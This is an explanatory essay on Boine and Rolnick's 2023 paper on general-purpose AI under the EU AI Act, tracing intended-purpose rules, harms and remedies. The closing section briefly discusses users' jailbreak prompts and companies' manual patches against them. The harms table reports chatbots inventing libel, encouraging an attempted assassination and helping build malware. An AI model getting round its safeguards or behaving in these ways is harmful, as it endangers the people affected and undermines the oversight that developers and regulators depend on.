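# Boine and Rolnick on General-Purpose AI in the EU AI Act: The "Square Peg" Paper

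## What is the paper, and what law was it written about?

In *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (2023), the legal scholar Claire Boine and the computer scientist David Rolnick argue that the European Union drafted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, without properly accounting for general-purpose AI, systems such as ChatGPT that have many different uses. The draft tied a company's safety duties to the company's intended use for its product, but a general-purpose system has no single intended use. The paper's subtitle, "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole", refers to lawmakers' later attempt to add provisions on general-purpose AI to a law built around end uses.

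### A conference draft and its later versions

Boine and Rolnick wrote the paper for We Robot, an annual conference on the law and policy of robots. Boston University and the MIT Media Lab hosted the 2023 meeting in Boston on 29 and 30 September. The organisers particularly wanted papers by co-authors from different fields, according to Boston University School of Law's *We Robot 2023* (2023). Boston University School of Law's *We Robot 2023 Conference Program* (2023) lists the paper on the second afternoon, in a joint session on the AI Act with Beatriz Botero Arcila's paper on liability for harm from AI. Margot Kaminski, a law professor who later co-wrote *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025), was the discussant for both papers.

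The version sent to the Boston conference was unfinished. In an opening note, Boine and Rolnick call it a work in progress, ask readers for missing citations, and promise to update it after the conference, before they submit it to a journal. The "Abstract" heading has no text under it, one footnote breaks off mid-sentence, and a comment reading "Hand-patch" is still in the margin. Some of the paper's looser sentences are best read with its draft status in mind.

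A revised version came out in early 2025 in the *Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology* (volume 26, issue 2) as *Why The AI Act Fails to Understand Generative AI*. It is also the second chapter of Boine's doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (2025), where the title ends in "General Purpose AI" instead of "Generative AI". Boine writes there that she updated the article many times because the law kept changing. The 2023 text is about drafts of the Act, while the thesis chapter begins with the adoption of the finished Act, so "the paper" is ambiguous without a date.

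Boine wrote most of the paper, including its legal argument. In a statement on co-authorship at the front of the thesis, she says that she drafted the manuscript alone. Rolnick, who specialises in deep learning at McGill University, checked the technical claims and wrote the definitions of generative AI and of "transfer and meta-learning systems" (systems designed to pick up a new ability with little extra training). The two wrote the definition of multimodal AI together. Rolnick also told Boine about hand patches, which are manual fixes that companies use to block one known bad output without fixing its cause. One of the paper's main recommendations is about these patches. Rolnick puts his own share of the final work at less than 5%.

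In February 2022 the French law journal *Dalloz IP/IT* had already published Boine's short article "L'IA générale et la proposition de règlement de la Commission européenne" ("General AI and the European Commission's proposed regulation"). In the thesis, Boine says she had read the first draft of the Act and concluded that its drafters were thinking of tools like COMPAS, which American courts use to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. She found nothing in the draft on systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, which she had tried herself. She mostly wanted to draw attention to the gap in the hope that the Commission would revise its text, and the article gave her a way into the policy debate.

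In the thesis, Boine also says she believes that she "may have been the first person" to use the term "General Purpose AI System" for a system with no intended purpose in the Act's sense. But on 29 November 2021, at least two months before the *Dalloz* article appeared, the member state then chairing the Council circulated a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), with a new article under which general-purpose AI systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". This counts against her being the first to use the term in print, though she may have used it earlier in conversation or in a manuscript.

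Boine discloses in her thesis that during her doctorate she worked in a think tank that did significant advocacy with the European Commission on the Act. She does not name the think tank. She also advised the Canadian government on its own AI legislation. The first page of the 2023 paper lists only the authors' academic posts. Because of her involvement, she sets out her own beliefs in the thesis, including that it is probably possible to build AI that can do most or all of what humans can do, and that such a development would deserve serious preparation.

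### The draft AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal for the AI Act, titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, on 21 April 2021. Its main legal basis was the EU's power to keep the internal market working, and Boine and Rolnick stress how closely the Commission followed product safety law. Such law requires manufacturers to meet certain requirements before putting a product on sale, and the AI Act would do the same for AI.

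A company's duties under the proposal depended on its system's risk tier. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, gives the four tiers as unacceptable, high, limited and low. The Commission wanted to ban the unacceptable practices, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. For a few other kinds of system, the main duty was transparency. The first article of the proposal, which the Council of the EU circulated for comment, lists these as systems that interact with people, systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric traits, and systems that generate or manipulate images, sound or video. Low-risk systems faced no new requirements.

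Most of the law's requirements applied to high-risk systems, and a system could be classed as high-risk in two ways. It could be a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a machine or a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or its intended purpose could be listed in Annex III of the proposal. The draft defined "intended purpose" as the use for which the provider intends the system, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Boine and Rolnick give the original Annex III list in full, and a shortened version follows.

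| Area | Uses that made a system high-risk |
|---|---|
| Biometric identification | Identifying people at a distance, live or from recordings |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for road traffic and for water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education and training | Deciding on admission; assessing students |
| Employment | Screening applicants; deciding on promotion and dismissal; allocating tasks; monitoring performance |
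| Essential services | Deciding who is eligible for public benefits; scoring credit; dispatching emergency services |
| Law enforcement | Predicting offences; lie detection; spotting deepfakes; weighing evidence; profiling; searching large data sets for patterns of crime |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Lie detection; assessing the risk a person poses; checking travel documents; examining applications |
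| Justice | Helping judges to research the law and apply it to the facts |

Boine and Rolnick divide the list into 21 uses. They judge that 18 of these help somebody decide whether a person gets access to an important service or can exercise a right, and that the other three (remote identification, infrastructure and deepfake detection) sometimes do. Because the list contains only uses, it does not include programs that write text as such. Such a program would have been high-risk only if its provider intended it for a listed use.

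The draft placed duties on several parties, which it called "operators". The two most important here are the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the user, who uses it professionally. The finished Act calls the user the "deployer", which is clearer because the person a system is used on is often a third party. In Boine and Rolnick's example, Microsoft provides a chatbot and a city puts it on its website to answer residents' questions. The city is the user, and the residents are not operators.

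It helps to follow the high-risk requirements through one case. Suppose that a company sells a program for screening job applications. Under the Commission's draft it would have to:

- run a risk management system for the whole life of the program, identifying the known and foreseeable risks and designing them out as far as possible;
- train and test the program on data with statistical properties that suit the people on whom employers will use it;
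- write technical documentation, keep logs, and give employers the information they need to use the program properly;
- make human oversight possible, so that a recruiter stays aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily;
- reach a level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that is appropriate to the program's intended purpose.

For the most part, the company would check all this itself and sign a declaration of conformity. It would not need to test beyond what the intended purpose required. Boine and Rolnick suggest that for a program like this one, it might be enough to check that it is not biased against legally protected groups.

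### General-purpose AI systems and foundation models

The term "general-purpose AI system" was rare before the EU took it up, and its meaning varied. Some computer scientists, including Stuart Russell, had used it to mean artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with human-level ability at most tasks. Boine recalls watching engineers and policymakers misunderstand each other for this reason. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) notes that several definitions were still being used in discussions of the Act at the start of 2023.

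One official draft definition covered systems that perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition or translation, and that people may use in many contexts. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems* argues that this wording does not separate general-purpose systems from the rest. A speech recogniser performs only one task, even if people use it in many contexts. The proposed alternative, defining generality by tasks, came from a working paper by Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues (2022), *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Boine was one of its five authors, and three of the others were at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

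Boine and Rolnick adopt that definition almost word for word in their 2023 paper. A general-purpose AI system can do a range of distinct tasks, or be adapted to do them, potentially including some it wasn't deliberately trained for. A foundation model is trained on broad data, usually by predicting parts of the data from other parts, and can be adapted to many further tasks. Their examples include GPT-4 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. They count foundation models as general-purpose systems but distinguish the two by design, because developers build foundation models to do many things, while a general-purpose system can do many things whether or not its developer planned it.

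Adapting a model often means fine-tuning it, which is training it further on data from one task so that it does that task better. The paper's example is chess. GPT-4 could play a little, probably because its training data contained descriptions of games, although OpenAI had not set out to teach it. It played badly and sometimes moved pieces to the wrong squares. Fine-tuning it on chess data would have made it much better.

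Besides this technical definition, the paper gives a legal one, in which general-purpose systems are those without an intended purpose in the Act's sense. Under the draft Act, the intended purpose is whatever use the provider states in its instructions and sales material. A company could therefore take a model that can do many tasks and sell it for only one of them, and that product would be general-purpose under the technical definition but not under the legal one. The final Act has separate definitions for general-purpose AI models and for the systems based on them.

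### Which texts the paper could see

An EU law like the AI Act begins with a proposal from the Commission. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, and the elected European Parliament then each settle their own position, and the three institutions negotiate a common text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Council settled its position in late 2022, and the Parliament settled its own in June 2023. Boine and Rolnick submitted their paper during the negotiations, which ended in December 2023. The EU adopted the law on 21 May 2024, and it entered into force as Regulation 2024/1689 on 1 August 2024, according to PPC Land (2026). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Dynamis LLP's *August Is Upon Us* (2026).

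The 2023 paper could therefore draw on the Commission, Council and Parliament texts, but not on any later version. When Boine and Rolnick write "the AI Act", they mean a draft. It is usually the Commission's in the first two parts of the paper, where they explain what is wrong with relying on intended purpose, and the Parliament's in their recommendations.

The Council already had a provision on general-purpose AI in 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Boine and Rolnick recount this later in the paper, but their introduction says that policymakers decided to add such provisions after the release. ChatGPT did change what the Parliament did. Ministers approved the Council's final text in December 2022, the month given in the paper's table of definitions, but Boine and Rolnick also say that the Council adopted it five days before ChatGPT came out. They seem to have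 in mind the Council of the EU's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), which is dated 25 November but is a note with which the member states' representatives sent the text up to the Council.

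## Why does the paper say that rules based on intended purpose cannot work for general-purpose AI?

Under the draft Act, a company had to meet many of the high-risk duties while it was still building a system, and those duties depended on the system's intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick argue that the maker of a general-purpose system cannot know in advance what it will be used for, and that whoever later puts it to a high-risk use cannot make up for duties that weren't met while it was being built.

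### Intended purpose in product safety law

The idea of intended purpose is much older than the AI Act. In EU product safety law, the same product may have to meet different requirements depending on what the manufacturer sells it for. Boine and Rolnick's example is geotextile, a permeable synthetic fabric that builders use to reinforce or drain the ground. They say that a manufacturer must follow the European standard EN 15382 if it sells the fabric for roads, and EN 13361 if it sells it for dams. The details are slightly off. According to the titles given in Boine's thesis, both standards cover geosynthetic barriers, which are meant to stop water, whereas a geotextile lets it through. The example still works, because the requirements for these barriers also depend on where builders will put them.

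Purpose matters in consumer law too, where a seller may not mislead a buyer about a product's "fitness for purpose". A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised. The seller had sold it for competitions, and it was too tall to enter them, though most pony buyers would not have cared about the difference.

Even whether a product works can depend on its intended purpose. EU rules on in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples such as blood, define a device's performance as its ability to achieve the purpose its manufacturer claims for it. Boine notes in her thesis that the final AI Act defines the performance of AI systems in almost the same way.

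In a White Paper of February 2020, before it drafted the Act, the Commission proposed to judge whether an AI application was high-risk by both its sector and its intended use. OpenAI released GPT-3 four months later, but the Commission kept this approach in its draft of April 2021. Boine and Rolnick call this path dependence, meaning that earlier decisions constrained later ones.

### What intended purpose decided in the draft

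The Commission's 2021 proposal used a system's intended purpose to help decide whether the system was high-risk and, if it was, to determine how much its provider had to do. Boine and Rolnick describe both uses correctly, but some of the article numbers they cite do not match the proposal.

| What depended on intended purpose | Article in the paper | Article in the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a system is high-risk | 7(2)(a) | 6, with Annex III |
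| How far testing must go | 9(7) | 9(6) |
| Whether the data suit the people affected | 10 | 10(3) |
| What level of accuracy is appropriate | 15 | 15(1) |
| How long to keep logs | 13 | 20(1) for providers, 29(5) for users |

Article 7(2)(a) told the Commission to consider intended purpose when adding new systems to the high-risk list, which is narrower than classification. For high-risk status, the Parliament's text refers to Article 6 in a passage Boine and Rolnick quote. Article 13 dealt with the information providers give to users. Boine's thesis still cites it for logs, although Article 13 of the finished Act is also about transparency, as *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* notes. None of these slips affects the argument.

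Tying the duties to a purpose made sense. A mistake matters more in a program that helps decide immigration cases than in one that recognises songs, so it is reasonable to demand more accuracy from the first. The limit on testing also spared companies needless work and kept them from having to reveal trade secrets. Boine and Rolnick compare it to the EU data protection rule that an organisation may collect only the personal data its purpose requires. They accept that the arrangement suits software built for one narrow job.

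### The argument step by step

Their objection is about the order of events. The draft's provisions, they write, "assume that the purpose comes first, and the system comes second chronologically". With a general-purpose system it is the other way round. The argument can be set out like this:

1. A provider must meet some of the high-risk duties while designing and training a system. For example, it must design out foreseeable risks and choose suitable data.
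2. What these duties require depends on the use and on the people affected.
3. At that stage, the provider of a general-purpose system knows neither.
4. The provider cannot prepare for every possible use instead. There are too many, and they would call for different data and training methods, which would defeat the point of building one general system.
5. So the provider cannot comply.
6. A user who wants to deploy the system in a high-risk setting must then bring it up to standard. This takes access to the training data, technical information about the model and, usually, the skill to fine-tune it.
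7. Most such users lack these things.
8. So the user cannot comply either.

The claim that providers do not know how people will use their systems is well supported. Boine and Rolnick cite work by Deep Ganguli and colleagues, who used a language model to reproduce COMPAS's predictions of reoffending. The same researchers observe that developers regularly discover unexpected abilities in their models.

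The claim that there are too many uses to prepare for is weaker. A chatbot has many uses, but only those on the high-risk list trigger the duties, and Boine and Rolnick count just 21 of these. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the list "narrow and specific". A provider could read it and guess that some customer would try to screen job applicants, but not the details on which the duties depend, such as which applicants, in which country and in what language.

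In the thesis, Boine softened the 2023 text a little, changing the claim that it "would not be possible" for a provider to comply in advance to "would be difficult". But the word "impossible" still appears three times in the lines that follow.

Boine and Rolnick call the result a stalemate and foresee three ways in which it could end:

- **Users do not comply.** They say that this already happened with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A small company or public office may not have the expertise for the self-assessment on which the Act relies.
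- **Nobody deploys general-purpose systems in high-risk settings.** Users may find it too much trouble to adapt them, or providers may restrict access.
- **Users do the work themselves.** They obtain the training data, write the documentation and fine-tune the model.

Boine and Rolnick think that users are unlikely to do all this work, because the users of high-risk systems are mostly local public bodies such as schools, courts and emergency services. They give no figures for this. The high-risk list also covers hiring and credit scoring, where the user may be a bank or a large employer with its own engineers. Adapting a model would be expensive for these users, but possible.

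### An example: a town and its benefit claims

Suppose a town licenses a general chatbot model from a large AI company. At first the model answers residents' questions on the town's website, which is not a high-risk use. Then the benefits office starts using it to read applications for housing support and recommend whether to grant them. Assessing eligibility for public benefits is on the high-risk list, so the same model now has a high-risk use.

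To comply, the company would have had to consider housing support while training the model. It would have had to list the ways in which such decisions go wrong, such as refusing a family because of a misread payslip, design against them, and set a tolerable rate of wrong refusals. It would also have had to check that its data suited the town's claimants, who may be older, poorer or less fluent in the local language than the people who wrote most of the text on the web. And it would have had to do the same for every other office that might later use the model.

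The town knows its claimants and its rules, but it did not build the model. It cannot check whether the training data represent the claimants, because it does not have the data. It also cannot easily document the model's design. If the model makes too many mistakes, the town probably has nobody who can fine-tune it.

The town can do somewhat more than Boine and Rolnick suggest. It could run the model on a few hundred claims that caseworkers have already decided, count the errors and compare them across groups of claimants. The town would learn a good deal about the model's accuracy and bias on this task without needing access to the training data. But it still wouldn't know where that data came from or how the company designed the model, so the duties on data and documentation would remain a problem.

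The Commission's draft also probably did not put all these duties on the town, since most of them fell on providers. Under Article 28 of the proposal, a user became a provider by changing the intended purpose of a system that was already high-risk, and a general chatbot was not high-risk. If the town had built its own claims tool on top of the model, it might have counted as a provider anyway. Boine and Rolnick say that users would break the law if they "simply deployed" a general-purpose system in a high-risk context, but do not identify the provision that leads to this result. They report that the Council's November 2021 text settled the matter by treating such a user as the provider.

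### Did the draft already cover unintended uses?

One objection is that Article 9(2)(b) of the draft required providers to evaluate the risks of both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses that depart from the intended purpose but that one could expect from ordinary human behaviour. A company that sells a chatbot to towns can surely foresee that a benefits office will try it on claims. Boine and Rolnick do not discuss this clause.

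The draft's requirement to consider foreseeable misuse helps only a little, because it was part of the risk management that Article 9 required only for high-risk systems. Foreseeable misuse could not put a system on the high-risk list, so Article 9 would never have applied to a company with a general chatbot. The definition of misuse also presupposes an intended purpose, and it is hard to say what would count as misusing a system meant for almost anything.

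### Can a provider just name a purpose?

The provider's own description determined the intended purpose, so the company could call its model a writing assistant and forbid customers to use it on benefit claims. The model's intended purpose would then not be high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems would not apply to the company.

Boine and Rolnick make this point too, about a Council text of May 2022. The text placed duties on providers of general-purpose systems but exempted those who explicitly excluded all high-risk uses. Boine and Rolnick expected providers to simply exclude those uses in their terms of use.

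The best reply is that an exclusion solves the company's legal problem but does not protect the town's claimants. If the benefits office ignores the terms, it is using a model that nobody has checked for the job. But that is a different objection from saying that providers cannot meet the high-risk duties. Those duties can only be impossible for a provider to meet if they apply to it, and under the 2021 draft they mostly did not apply to providers of general-purpose systems. Boine's thesis more accurately describes such systems as "outside the scope and thus not regulated". The impossibility argument is therefore better read as a warning against extending the existing duties to these systems without rewriting them.

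### Should the law regulate uses anyway?

Wang, Selbst and colleagues agree that general-purpose AI breaks the assumptions behind earlier rules but draw nearly the opposite lesson. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026), they recommend that rules generally target what people use AI for and what effects it has. A 2025 version of the paper was called "Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation".

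They argue that different uses of one model have little in common. A model that ranks job applicants may discriminate, one that writes children's stories may produce unsuitable material, and one that writes software may introduce security holes. A rule for the model as a whole has to ignore these differences and rely on technical features such as the computing power used in training, which are often poor guides to harm. Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on such features only as a last resort, for instance against catastrophic risks. They also doubt that anyone can evaluate a model properly apart from its use, because concrete harms depend on both the model and its setting.

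On this view, the draft was right to single out decisions about benefits, whatever software the town uses to make them. The town would test the model on its own benefit claims, and the company would supply the information the town cannot get itself. This would answer the part of Boine and Rolnick's argument about users lacking access to what they need.

Wang and colleagues do not list shared duties among their recommendations, but much of what they say about the supply chain supports the idea. They think the companies at the top of the chain should still bear responsibility, because they control the models and have great market power. They also warn that duties would be hard to share. Once a customer has fine-tuned a model or built it into something else, it may be impossible to tell whose part of the system caused a harm. A small town also has little bargaining power against a large AI company,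 so the law would probably have to require the company to hand over the information.

Wang and colleagues cite Boine and Rolnick only for the fact that the Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI, and do not discuss the impossibility argument. But if Wang and colleagues' approach is workable, the argument applies only to use-based rules that make one party responsible, at the design stage, for facts that only another party will know.

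### What if the law is meant to keep these systems out?

If general-purpose systems stay out of high-risk settings because their makers cannot show that they meet the requirements, the law may be working as it should. When a fabric cannot meet the standard for dams, it is not used in dams, and nobody blames the standard. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot whose maker cannot show that it treats benefit claimants accurately and fairly. Boine and Rolnick mention keeping these systems out of high-risk settings as one possible end to the stalemate, but they do not explain what would be wrong with it.

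Margot Kaminski, the paper's discussant in Boston, made a related criticism. According to Boine's thesis, Kaminski pointed out that Boine seemed to assume developments in AI were inescapable, and directed her to science and technology studies, a field that examines how societies shape their technology. Boine accepts the point and writes that she had fallen prey to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own necessity and shapes society without being shaped by it. She also recalls complaining to an engineer from the AI company Anthropic that people were building AI agents to replace themselves. The engineer replied that this was a choice, and that they could build tools instead.

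If building general-purpose AI is a choice, the law need not accommodate it everywhere. A company that wants to sell to benefits offices can build a system for them. The 2023 paper comes close to this position in its conclusion, where Boine and Rolnick write that "it is not the law that should adapt to AI developers" and that developers should change how they train their systems to fit the law. Earlier, they say that lawmakers should not lower their requirements just because the technology cannot yet meet them. These statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that the draft was defective because providers could not comply with it.

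Boine's revised chapter keeps the argument and its three outcomes almost unchanged. It adds an idea from the technology law scholar Meg Leta Jones, that law helps determine how people understand a technology. Boine suggests that EU policymakers may have defined AI as statistical software because this fit their existing product safety law.

The best defence of the paper is that the draft would not have kept general-purpose systems out of high-risk uses in practice, since it contained no explicit ban. The company could sell its model as a general assistant and have no duties under the high-risk rules, while the town would have to work out whether it was breaking the law. The town seems more likely to go ahead without complying than to hold back. If lawmakers wanted to keep such systems away from benefit claims, they needed to say so and give somebody the job of enforcing it. Kaminski accepts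 at least the premise of this defence. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by Kaminski and Andrew Selbst, cites Boine and Rolnick for the point that a law centred on purpose "breaks down" for general-purpose systems.

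## What harms did the paper think the draft missed, and what remedies did it propose?

Boine and Rolnick trace the draft's reliance on intended purpose to a narrow idea of how AI does harm. In the 2023 paper, they find three beliefs behind the Commission's text and argue that all of them fail for general-purpose systems:

- An AI system is dangerous only when somebody uses it in a high-stakes setting, such as a court or a benefits office.
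- The harm falls on individuals, not on groups or on society as a whole.
- The harm comes from the data, so better data would prevent it.

### How COMPAS shaped the idea of AI

According to Boine and Rolnick, until the late 2010s most people thought of AI systems as agents, machines that make a plan and carry it out, like household robots. The Commission's definition of April 2018 still described systems that act "with some degree of autonomy". Two scandals changed this view. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. In 2018 the press revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to target election advertising at people based on their psychological traits.

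Both companies used fairly simple statistics. Boine and Rolnick compare COMPAS to a teacher who plots the heights and weights of 20 pupils, fits a line to the points, and uses it to guess a new pupil's weight from her height. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, had far more data and fitted a more complicated curve. Boine and Rolnick say that each COMPAS score used five or six variables, such as age at first arrest. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, put the number at 137. The larger figure may include everything the program records about a defendant, rather than only the variables used in a single score.

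Northpointe did not describe COMPAS as AI, but journalists and policymakers did. According to the paper, lawmakers came to see AI as software that scores people, and saw harm as a wrong or biased score.

The high-risk list itself is the best evidence for this history. In her thesis, Boine recognises several well-known cases in it: Clearview AI's facial recognition, COMPAS, and Amazon's biased résumé-screening tool. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), the earlier version of Wang and colleagues' paper, supports the general point that policymakers spent a decade designing their tools around predictive AI.

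The other evidence is weaker. Boine and Rolnick point out that biased prediction of reoffending is one of the few concrete harms in the European Commission's White Paper, *On Artificial Intelligence* (2020). But the Commission cites a study of juvenile justice in Catalonia, not COMPAS, and mentions differences between women and men and between foreigners and nationals. Boine is therefore wrong to say in her thesis that both of the White Paper's examples of bias came from the United States. The Catalan study still suggests that the Commission was thinking about risk scores, but not that an American scandal prompted it to.

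Boine and Rolnick also report that a Google Scholar search for "COMPAS", "propublica" and "bias" found 2,190 manuscripts from 2017 to 2020 (the thesis gives 2,220). These figures show that scholars wrote a lot about COMPAS, but not that the Commission paid attention. Some of the manuscripts must have appeared after the White Paper of February 2020, and there is no comparable count for other concerns of the time, such as self-driving cars.

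The changing definitions of AI are mixed evidence that the drafters mainly had risk scores in mind. The 2021 draft fits that account in that it dropped the word "autonomy", called AI "software", and listed statistical methods next to machine learning. ITIF's *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral* (2023), from a Washington think tank, criticises the draft for covering many systems that need no regulation. But the same definition also covered deep learning, and its list of outputs an AI system might generate began with "content". GPT-3 fell within the definition, so the drafters were not thinking only of risk scores.

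### Did the draft really rest on these beliefs?

The three beliefs are too absolute as a description of the draft. In most settings, not only high-stakes ones, the draft required chatbots to identify themselves as AI and deepfakes to carry a label. Its high-risk list included the water and electricity supply, where a failure could hurt a whole town. Only one of its main requirements for high-risk systems was about data. In the White Paper, the European Commission named both design flaws and biased data as sources of risk, and mentioned malicious use in a footnote.

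The draft focused mostly on biased decisions about individuals. Boine and Rolnick give good examples of what this left out. In one, American lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The draft's high-risk list covered tools that help judges apply the law, but not tools that help lawyers argue before them. The paper also cites the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who counts election interference and polarisation as harms to society that go beyond the individual.

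Better data also cannot correct what people do with a system's output. In her thesis, Boine adds an example from Alex Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override a risk tool's recommendation and impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on similar white defendants.

### The table of harms

Boine and Rolnick list eight harms that general-purpose systems might cause. The examples vary a good deal in strength.

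| Harm | Example in the 2023 paper | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | ChatGPT translates gender-neutral pronouns as "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses | Research finding |
| Disclosure ratcheting (drawing out personal information by seeming to share some) | A friendly computer says that it is an optimist and asks about you | Invented example |
| Anthropomorphising | Some users of the companion app Replika became depressed and suicidal after the company removed its romantic features | Press reports |
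| Deepfakes | People make pornographic images of real women without their consent | Press reports |
| Libel | ChatGPT made up an embezzlement accusation against the radio host Mark Walters | Real output, but a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 |
| Harmful advice | A chatbot encouraged a man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 | Real case |
| Malware | A security company used ChatGPT to build malware that keeps changing to avoid detection | Demonstration |
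| Weapons of mass destruction | ChaosGPT, a program set up to "destroy humanity", gathered research on such weapons | Stunt |

For each harm, Boine and Rolnick ask whether very strict data governance would prevent it. For bias, they answer "Potentially but unlikely", because even textbooks contain stereotypes and people can misread a fair output. For the other seven harms, they answer no.

The table's seven "no" answers are right if data governance means making sure that data are accurate and representative, because such data can still include dangerous material. But developers also choose what to leave out. OpenAI says it removed some erotic text from GPT-4's training data, and a developer could do the same with sexual images or dangerous chemistry. Data governance could therefore do more than the table suggests, though probably not enough by itself.

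The 2025 version of the table lists nine harms. Boine adds the loss of skills through over-reliance on AI, renames anthropomorphising "emotional reliance", and shortens the verdict on bias to "Unlikely".

In the list of beliefs, she also replaces the belief that harm falls only on individuals with the belief that risk rises with a system's general capability. The new belief reflects the computing threshold in the finished Act.

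### Two experiments behind the argument

Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict reoffending and compared the results with COMPAS, so Boine and Rolnick's word "reproduce" is not exactly right. The data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and recorded whether each had reoffended. Ganguli and colleagues gave the models short descriptions of the defendants from an earlier study, in which people with little or no experience of criminal justice had used them to make the same prediction.

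| | Largest language model | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63% | 66% |
| False alarms among Black defendants who did not reoffend | 30% | 45% |
| False alarms among white defendants who did not reoffend | 12.6% | 24% |

The model raised fewer false alarms than COMPAS but was less accurate overall, so it must have missed more of the people who reoffended. The racial gap in its false alarms was smaller in percentage points but larger in proportion. Black defendants were about 2.4 times as likely as white defendants to get a false alarm from the model, compared with 1.9 times with COMPAS.

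The experiment is good evidence that somebody can put a general model to a high-risk use its developer never planned, in this case predicting reoffending. It doesn't show that the model predicts reoffending well. Ganguli and colleagues chose the task because its problems are so obvious, and they say that nobody should use language models for it. The experiment also doesn't show that general-purpose AI does harm outside high-stakes settings, since predicting reoffending was already on the high-risk list.

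The other experiment used a drug-discovery model. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported it in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. In less than six hours, the model proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Boine and Rolnick call these "40,000 biochemical weapons", which goes too far, because they were computer predictions and the researchers did not make any of the molecules.

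The experiment supports the claim that harm can arise without bad data, because better data on toxicity would make such a model more dangerous. But it has little bearing on general-purpose AI, because the model was a narrow tool with a clear intended purpose, and the danger came from people using it for the opposite purpose.

### Emergent abilities and agents since 2023

Boine and Rolnick call an ability "emergent" if a model acquires it without being trained for it. Such abilities can seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

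Boine acknowledges in her thesis that people have sometimes overestimated emergence, and cites a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer that counts only if all four digits are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will solve about 6% of the sums, while one that gets each digit right 95% of the time will solve about 81%. The score jumps even though accuracy on each digit has less than doubled. This only partly solves the problem for a regulator, because a developer may still not know which useful or dangerous tasks a new model will be able to do.

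Some of the 2023 statements are now out of date. GPT-4's poor chess no longer indicates what language models can do. The claim that GPT-4 could reason and "rarely makes mistakes" was too generous even then, and the 2025 version omits it. Boine and Rolnick also wrote that language models could make plans but not act on them without access to a computer interface or a robot, though they noted that people were already working on this. By late 2026, companies were selling agents that use computers and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

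Boine and Rolnick's broader prediction that general-purpose systems would become more autonomous has held up very well, better than their examples, such as AutoGPT. AutoGPT was an early program that fed a chatbot's answers back to it so that it could work through a plan.

### Publishing hand patches

Companies steer their models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kinds more likely. Boine and Rolnick stress that this does not create hard rules, so a model that usually refuses to write racist text may still occasionally produce it. They say OpenAI therefore also wrote fixed rules into GPT-4 and, whenever users posted a new way around them, added code to block that particular prompt.

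Boine and Rolnick worried that such patches would count as compliance. The Parliament's draft gave companies 15 working days to correct a system that broke the rules, and a company could meet the deadline with a manual patch that left the cause in place. If companies had to publish their patches, policymakers and outside groups could see which problems remained.

OpenAI's account of GPT-4 is different. In its March 2023 technical report, the company says it asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour and used their findings to improve the model. It also used automated classifiers during training to reward the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. These methods change the model's general behaviour rather than blocking one prompt at a time. OpenAI also describes monitoring for abuse, which may involve narrower fixes. The 2023 paper gives no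 source for its claim about prompt-by-prompt code, and Boine's thesis cites only a web guide for ChatGPT users.

Developers do seem to patch some outputs by hand, though. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements about him. Blocking his name protects him but doesn't stop the model from making up stories about other people.

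Publishing a list of hand patches would also reveal the weaknesses they cover. Software companies usually try to repair a flaw before they publish it, but a hand patch by definition leaves the flaw in place. Boine and Rolnick do not discuss this problem. Companies could instead report their patches confidentially to the AI Office, but outside researchers would then learn nothing about them.

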